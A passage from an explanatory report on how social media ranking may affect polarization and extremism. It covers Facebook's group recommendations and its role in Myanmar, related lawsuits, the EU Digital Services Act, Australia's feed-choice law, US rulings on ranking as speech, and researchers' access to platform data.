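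Running the experiment for longer or recruiting more people doesn't help, because writers respond to their whole audience and a few thousand participants are a tiny part of it. A company could test for an effect on supply by experimenting on writers instead of readers. It could reduce the extra reach of hostile posts for a random half of politicians and news outlets, then compare what the two halves write over the following year. Writers would still copy rivals in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is, but the result would be much better evidence than a trend in anger.

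### How people found extremist groups

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Wall Street Journal, 2020) describes another Facebook document, a 2016 presentation in which a company researcher found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

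The figure measures how people came to join a group, which only the company could track, and it is far more direct evidence than an outside audit. But it doesn't show how many of these people would have found the group anyway through a search or a friend. Comparing it with the figure for ordinary groups would also help. If recommendations produced 60% of joins to gardening groups, 64% would mean that Facebook's tools promoted extremist groups about as much as any others. If the figure for gardening groups were 20%, the tools would seem to have been particularly likely to lead people to extremist groups. In either case, the company was helping extremist groups to grow. The figure doesn't measure whether members became more extreme after joining.

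A Facebook spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and was no longer the same. The company also pointed to its rules against recommending groups that broke its policies. In January 2021, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would stop recommending civic and political groups, extending a temporary measure from the American election. This change removes the tool the presentation blamed, at least for groups that Facebook recognizes as political.

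### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious accusations against a recommender system concern Myanmar, where the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, in August 2017. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. In 2018, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission said the country's top generals should be investigated for genocide. It also described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet.

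Much of the evidence concerns moderation, meaning the removal of posts that break a platform's rules. The UN mission called Facebook's response slow and ineffective. Reuters reported in 2018 that only two people reviewing problem posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. It also found more than a thousand posts attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims still online. After an assessment it had commissioned, Facebook agreed in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. This admission concerned enforcement, not whether Facebook's ranking had promoted the posts.

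The army also ran a propaganda operation. According to The New York Times (2018), as many as 700 people worked on it, often through pages that appeared to be about celebrities or entertainment. In August 2018 Facebook removed 52 pages and 18 accounts linked to the army, with almost 12 million followers in total. Posts from pages of that size would have reached a large audience even in a chronological feed.

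Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's ranking algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya, and that better moderation alone could not have solved the problem. The report relies on interviews with refugees and activists, and on internal documents released by the former employee Frances Haugen. In a document from 2019, an employee wrote that there was compelling evidence that virality, recommendations and optimizing for engagement helped hate speech and misinformation to flourish. The employee was describing Facebook as a whole, though, not Myanmar in 2017.

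Amnesty's most specific evidence about ranking in Myanmar is an internal analysis of a video featuring Ashin Wirathu, a Buddhist monk known for preaching against Muslims. More than 70% of the video's views came from a feature that suggested what to watch next, so most viewers had not gone looking for it. This is good evidence that the recommender could spread such material, but the analysis dates from 2020, three years after the army's campaign. The January 2018 ranking change also came too late to contribute to the 2017 violence, although Facebook was already using an older form of engagement-based ranking then.

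It is therefore well documented that Facebook carried incitement and failed to remove much of it, and that its systems later promoted similar material. Nobody outside the company can say how many fewer people would have seen incitement in 2017 without ranking, or whether fewer would have died. The UN mission called for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and regretted that the company could not provide data on hate speech in the country. In response to Amnesty's report, Meta said that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable and had given data to UN investigators.

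Courts have not established whether Facebook's ranking contributed to violence. Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California in December 2021 for more than $150 billion, but a federal court dismissed the case without a trial. A related case in Kenya concerns the war in northern Ethiopia. One plaintiff is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021 after people attacked him in Facebook posts and revealed where he could be found. The plaintiffs want the court to order changes to Facebook's ranking and compensation for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but the High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case. If the case goes to trial, the judges could ask for records of how many people saw the posts because Facebook had recommended them.

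## What governments and courts require of recommenders

Lawsuits over ranking usually start after someone has been hurt. The European Union and Australia have passed laws that apply before then, requiring companies to look for risks in their recommenders and offer users a different feed. In the United States, judges disagree about whether ranking posts counts as speech, which limits what legislators can do. Some of these laws could change what political camps see of each other, though reducing hostility between the camps is not the main purpose of any of them.

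### The Digital Services Act, article by article

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the first supranational law on the transparency and controllability of recommender systems, according to Reviglio and Fabbri (2024). Some of its rules cover nearly all online platforms. The strictest apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission enforces those rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

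| Article | What the platform must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommenders | What the ranking does to people's feeds |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks every year | How to measure them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | Which measures to use |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | How that version orders posts |
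| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Whether anyone runs the necessary experiments |

Article 27 applies to platforms of nearly every size. It requires them to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). The law firm Freshfields notes that they don't have to list every parameter. Twitter could probably have met this requirement in 2023 by stating that it ranked tweets by predicted reactions and that replies counted for more than likes, without saying how much more. Even with the full formula, users would not have learned that the ranked feed was angrier than the chronological one, which Milli and colleagues found by collecting people's feeds.

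Articles 34 and 35 go further, because they deal with effects. The largest platforms must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

They must consider how their recommenders influence each of these risks. Polarization is not on the list, but it fits best under civic discourse. A legal post can still contribute to such a risk.

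The company carries out the assessment itself and chooses how to respond to the result. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and gives testing and adapting the recommender as one example. To show that its ranking poses little risk to civic discourse, a platform could report the share of views that went to rule-breaking posts, which might be well under 1%. But hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants in Piccardi and colleagues' trial saw on X, and many of those presumably broke no rule. The platform would look much riskier if it also had to count hostile posts that its rules allow.

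The Act addresses this problem through outside scrutiny. Independent auditors check compliance every year, though the platform hires and pays them. The Commission can also demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it, and can reject the company's measures as ineffective. To reject them convincingly, it needs evidence of the ranking's effects.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour. A chronological feed meets the requirement, but so would a feed that showed everyone the most widely shared posts. Such a feed might be more hostile than the personalized one, since American politicians and news outlets get about twice as many shares when they post about the opposing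 side as when they post about their own.

Offering a choice of feeds also does little if the platform doesn't keep the user's selection. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen one without it. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and make the option easier to find.

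### Which enforcement concerns ranking

The Commission issued its first fine under the Act on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts X had verified, that its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerns the order of posts. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok that concerned only its advertising archive.

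The Commission has dealt with ranking in separate proceedings.

| Date | Company | Step concerning the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Meta | Opened an investigation that covered the demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram |
| May 2024 | Meta | Opened an investigation into whether the design of both services, including their algorithms, draws minors into compulsive use and rabbit holes |
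| December 2024 | TikTok | Opened an investigation into election risks, including manipulation of the recommender, after Romania's presidential election |
| January 2025 | X | Demanded internal documents about the recommender and ordered X to preserve records of changes to it |
| January 2026 | X | Extended its investigation to cover systemic risks from the recommender, including the switch to a Grok-based system |
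| February 2026 | TikTok | Reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations |

By February 2026, more than two years after opening its first case against X, the Commission had not fined any company over ranking. A preliminary finding carries no penalty, and the company can still contest it or offer changes. The finding against TikTok is the most direct challenge to a recommender in the table, and the Commission suggested that TikTok might have to adapt the system. But that finding concerns compulsive use and well-being, and a feed could become less addictive without treating the opposing camp more fairly.

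The cases on TikTok in Romania and on X are more directly about politics. In the Romanian case, the Commission is concerned that coordinated or automated accounts exploited the recommender. This is separate from the claim that the ranking itself favours hostility, and a platform could prevent such exploitation without changing how it ranks hostile content.

Under the Act, a company can also face scrutiny for showing less politics, as Meta did. Meta could have defended its demotion of political content as a way of calming its feeds, but the Commission asked whether the policy itself endangered civic discourse. Hiding news and campaigning along with insults may reduce one risk on the Article 34 list while increasing another.

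### Australia's choice of default feed

Australia first debated a more radical idea, making personalized recommendations opt-in. Angus and Nagappa, in *Australians could soon be able to choose what appears*, describe a campaign for this by Teach Us Consent, the organization of the sexual consent activist Chanel Contos. Everyone would start with a chronological feed from the accounts they follow. Some news reports said the government planned the same thing, but its proposal was weaker.

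The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a plan under which platforms would notify new and existing users and ask which feed they want to see by default. Users could choose a feed with personalized recommendations or one showing the friends and creators they follow. The government said it aimed to give people over 16 more choice and control, but it did not promise to reduce polarization. According to ACS, the government called the model neither opt-in nor opt-out because platforms would have to offer both options.

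The draft law published that day, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), does not mention chronological feeds in its sections on the duty. It lets the minister require particular services to provide "user empowerment tools", which let users manage how features such as recommendations work for them. The bill defines a recommender feature as the ability to select material using any information associated with a user's account and display it to that user. Read literally, this includes a plain chronological feed, because the list of accounts a user follows is such information. The minister therefore has to specify in the rules which kinds of selection a user can turn off.

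Stan's *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in October with 23 amendments. The revised version reduced the minister's own powers, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). The government then made a deal with the Greens that gave Australians the right to sue platforms that breach their duty of care and raised the maximum fine to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 on 25 November, and the House gave final approval by 97 to 43, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026).

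No platform has to change its feed yet. The duty takes effect after 12 months, and the government is still consulting on which services must offer the choice and how the controls should work. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts, but not how the platform orders them. Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking favoured toxic tweets even among posts from followed accounts. So if the rules allow platforms to rank the second feed by predicted engagement, people who choose it could still see the most hostile posts from the accounts they follow.

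The law also requires platforms to assess their risks every year. The September draft also required an assessment before any change that could create new risks. Platforms had to keep each assessment for at least six years and give it to the online safety regulator within 30 days of a request. The regulator could also set the benchmarks and metrics. If it uses that power, this answers the objection that companies choose their own measures better than the EU's approach does.

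But the Australian duty covers fewer kinds of harm. The draft's list of seriously harmful material includes child abuse, explicit threats of violence, support for terrorism and encouragement of suicide. A post that calls the other party's voters stupid and corrupt would not normally qualify. UTS (2026) notes that the assessments could in theory cover any type of risk, but finds little to suggest that they would include risks to democracy or elections, which are central to the European law.

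Critics object to the law for different reasons. Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, welcome the duty of care but argue that algorithms are not in themselves the problem. An academic interviewed in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* calls an opt-out "the weakest version of a good idea", because most people will never find the switch and the platform will go on profiling them. The academic thinks the safer setting should be the default.

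The Australian government says platforms must ask every user whether they want personalised recommendations, and respect the answer. Users would then not have to find a hidden setting, but the requirement doesn't address profiling. When reporters asked whether the system should be opt-in or opt-out, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that users, not big tech, should choose, according to a government transcript. She wanted large fines for companies that ignored users' choices.

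Other critics think the law goes too far. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. ABC News reports that the American ambassador, David Brat, said vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This objection has some merit for the duty to prevent harm, because a company facing a fine of 5% of its turnover may well remove borderline posts to be safe. It applies much less to the choice of feed, which removes nothing from the platform.

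### What people say they want from a feed

A September 2026 poll suggests that many people would welcome such a choice. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest social media users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

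The heaviest users see the most posts, so their preferences have a disproportionate effect on total exposure. Suppose they are a fifth of all users but account for 60% of the time spent. For 46% of all users to prefer a chronological feed, about 48% of the other users must prefer one. If everyone got the feed they preferred and spent as much time on it as before, chronological feeds would account for about 42% of the time, so the heavy users' preference for algorithms would reduce the reach of chronological feeds only slightly.

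A larger problem is that people often don't act on such preferences. Most of the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default ranked feed. They were frequent users of a single platform, so they aren't directly comparable with YouGov's respondents. Still, the gap between stated preferences and behavior suggests that the wording and timing of Australia's notification will affect the outcome more than whether the option exists.

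Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). Hutchinson replies that less time spent scrolling might be good for society. Both points fit the Meta experiments, in which a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook but had no detectable effect on polarization. A law that persuades more people to switch to chronological feeds may therefore satisfy their preferences without making them less polarized.

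A nationwide change could also affect what people post, which those experiments could not measure. Researchers could look for such an effect if platforms introduced the notification in some Australian regions several months before others.

### Whether ranking is speech

American plaintiffs must first overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In 2019, a federal appeals court in New York held in *Force v. Facebook* that this protection also covers recommending those posts. On that view, a company is no more liable for showing a violent post to many people who never looked for it than for storing it.

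The constitutional question is whether the First Amendment protects ranking. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts, because their legislators believed platforms were silencing conservatives. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It added that a government may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views.

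The majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether an algorithm expresses anything if it simply shows each person what it predicts they will like.

A lawyer for X could call its ranking editorial judgement, because people at the company chose the weights and decided, for instance, that a report should count heavily against a post. A lawyer for a state could answer that the formula scores a furious reply and a delighted one alike, and that nobody at X intends any message by the result. The state's argument seems stronger for ranking based purely on engagement, and X's seems stronger for ranking that deliberately demotes insults or rewards agreement.

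American law probably leaves platforms to decide whether to adopt the more promising designs for reducing polarization. *Moody* suggests that courts would strike down a law ordering platforms to demote hostile posts or use bridging-based ranking, because it would override their editorial choices in order to improve public debate. A law requiring a chronological option would have a better chance, since it would apply regardless of what the posts contained. But in trials, demoting hostile posts reduced affective polarization, while chronological feeds had no detectable effect on it.

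If ranking is the platform's own speech, the platform may also be responsible for it. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died after TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (August 2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to hold that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression. Section 230 shields platforms from liability only for information that others provide, so it did not block her mother's claims about the recommendation. The ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable, and it binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands.

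Courts elsewhere have disagreed in cases closer to political hatred. The daughter of a pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered in a Charleston church in 2015 sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize him. In February 2025, another federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her main claims. Later that year, a New York appeals court dismissed similar claims over the racist mass shooting in Buffalo in 2022. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protects platforms if recommendations are other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects them if recommendations are the platforms' own speech.

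That reasoning may be too broad. The First Amendment does not protect all speech from liability, and newspapers can be sued for defamation in articles they chose to print. But even if more courts follow *Anderson*, a plaintiff must still prove that the recommendation caused the harm, which is easier when a child copied a video within days of seeing it than when a man's views hardened over years.

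State legislators have had more success with minors' feeds. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 bar platforms from showing minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent, but still allow posts from accounts the minors follow. In September 2025, a federal appeals court temporarily let most of the California law stand. It said that whether a personalized feed is expressive depends on the facts about each platform's algorithm. These laws aim to limit compulsive use, and they leave the feeds of nearly all voters unchanged.

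Bills in Congress have taken two approaches. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act would make large platforms let users switch to a feed that does not rely on personal data they had not expressly provided for that purpose. It resembles Article 38 and would affect only people who switch. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 as part of a package on children's safety, but the House did not vote on it. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would let people sue large platforms whose recommenders foreseeably contribute to physical injury or death. This would give companies a reason to change the ranking for everyone, but only where they expect physical harm. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

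### What researchers are allowed to see

Regulators and judges can only act on effects that someone has measured, and the companies hold most of the necessary data. Published code, browser extensions and panels of volunteers leave gaps that a platform could fill from its own records. Platforms also constantly run experiments on their ranking and normally keep the results private.

*Regulating high-reach AI* notes that companies' terms of service have long made independent research harder. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is meant to change this. It lets eligible researchers collect public data from the largest platforms, such as posts and share counts, and lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. Verfassungsblog (2023) argued that such access would add scrutiny beyond risk assessments and audits, and that auditors could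 also use the researchers' findings.

The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters makes the final decision. For Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, that country is Ireland. The rules give examples of data researchers might request, including individual users' exposure to content, the data used to personalize recommendations and the results of tests of new features. With the test results, researchers could see how a change in ranking had affected hundreds of thousands of people without recruiting any of them.

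Researchers have had difficulty getting public data from platforms. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to follow public posts. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data so burdensome to obtain that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data. In its decision against X that December, it found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. The resulting fine, the only one the Commission had imposed by February 2026, did not concern ranking, but part of it concerned researchers' access to public data, and studying such data is one of the main ways to find out what ranking does.

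Researchers could not answer every question with internal data either. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. Article 40 gives researchers access to records but does not let them require a platform to run an experiment. Companies mostly test for engagement, so their results may show that a ranking increased replies but not how people felt about the other party afterwards. Researchers could measure this by surveying volunteers and, with their consent, linking the answers to the platform's logs.

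Australia may offer another route. Its September draft provided for a data access scheme for online safety research. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists "sock puppet identities" (fake accounts) under research and data access. Audits with fake accounts have produced much of the evidence on YouTube and some of the best on X, but they often break platforms' rules against such accounts. If the final scheme protects researchers who use fake accounts, an Australian team could check what each default feed shows supporters of different parties without waiting for a company to hand over its data.
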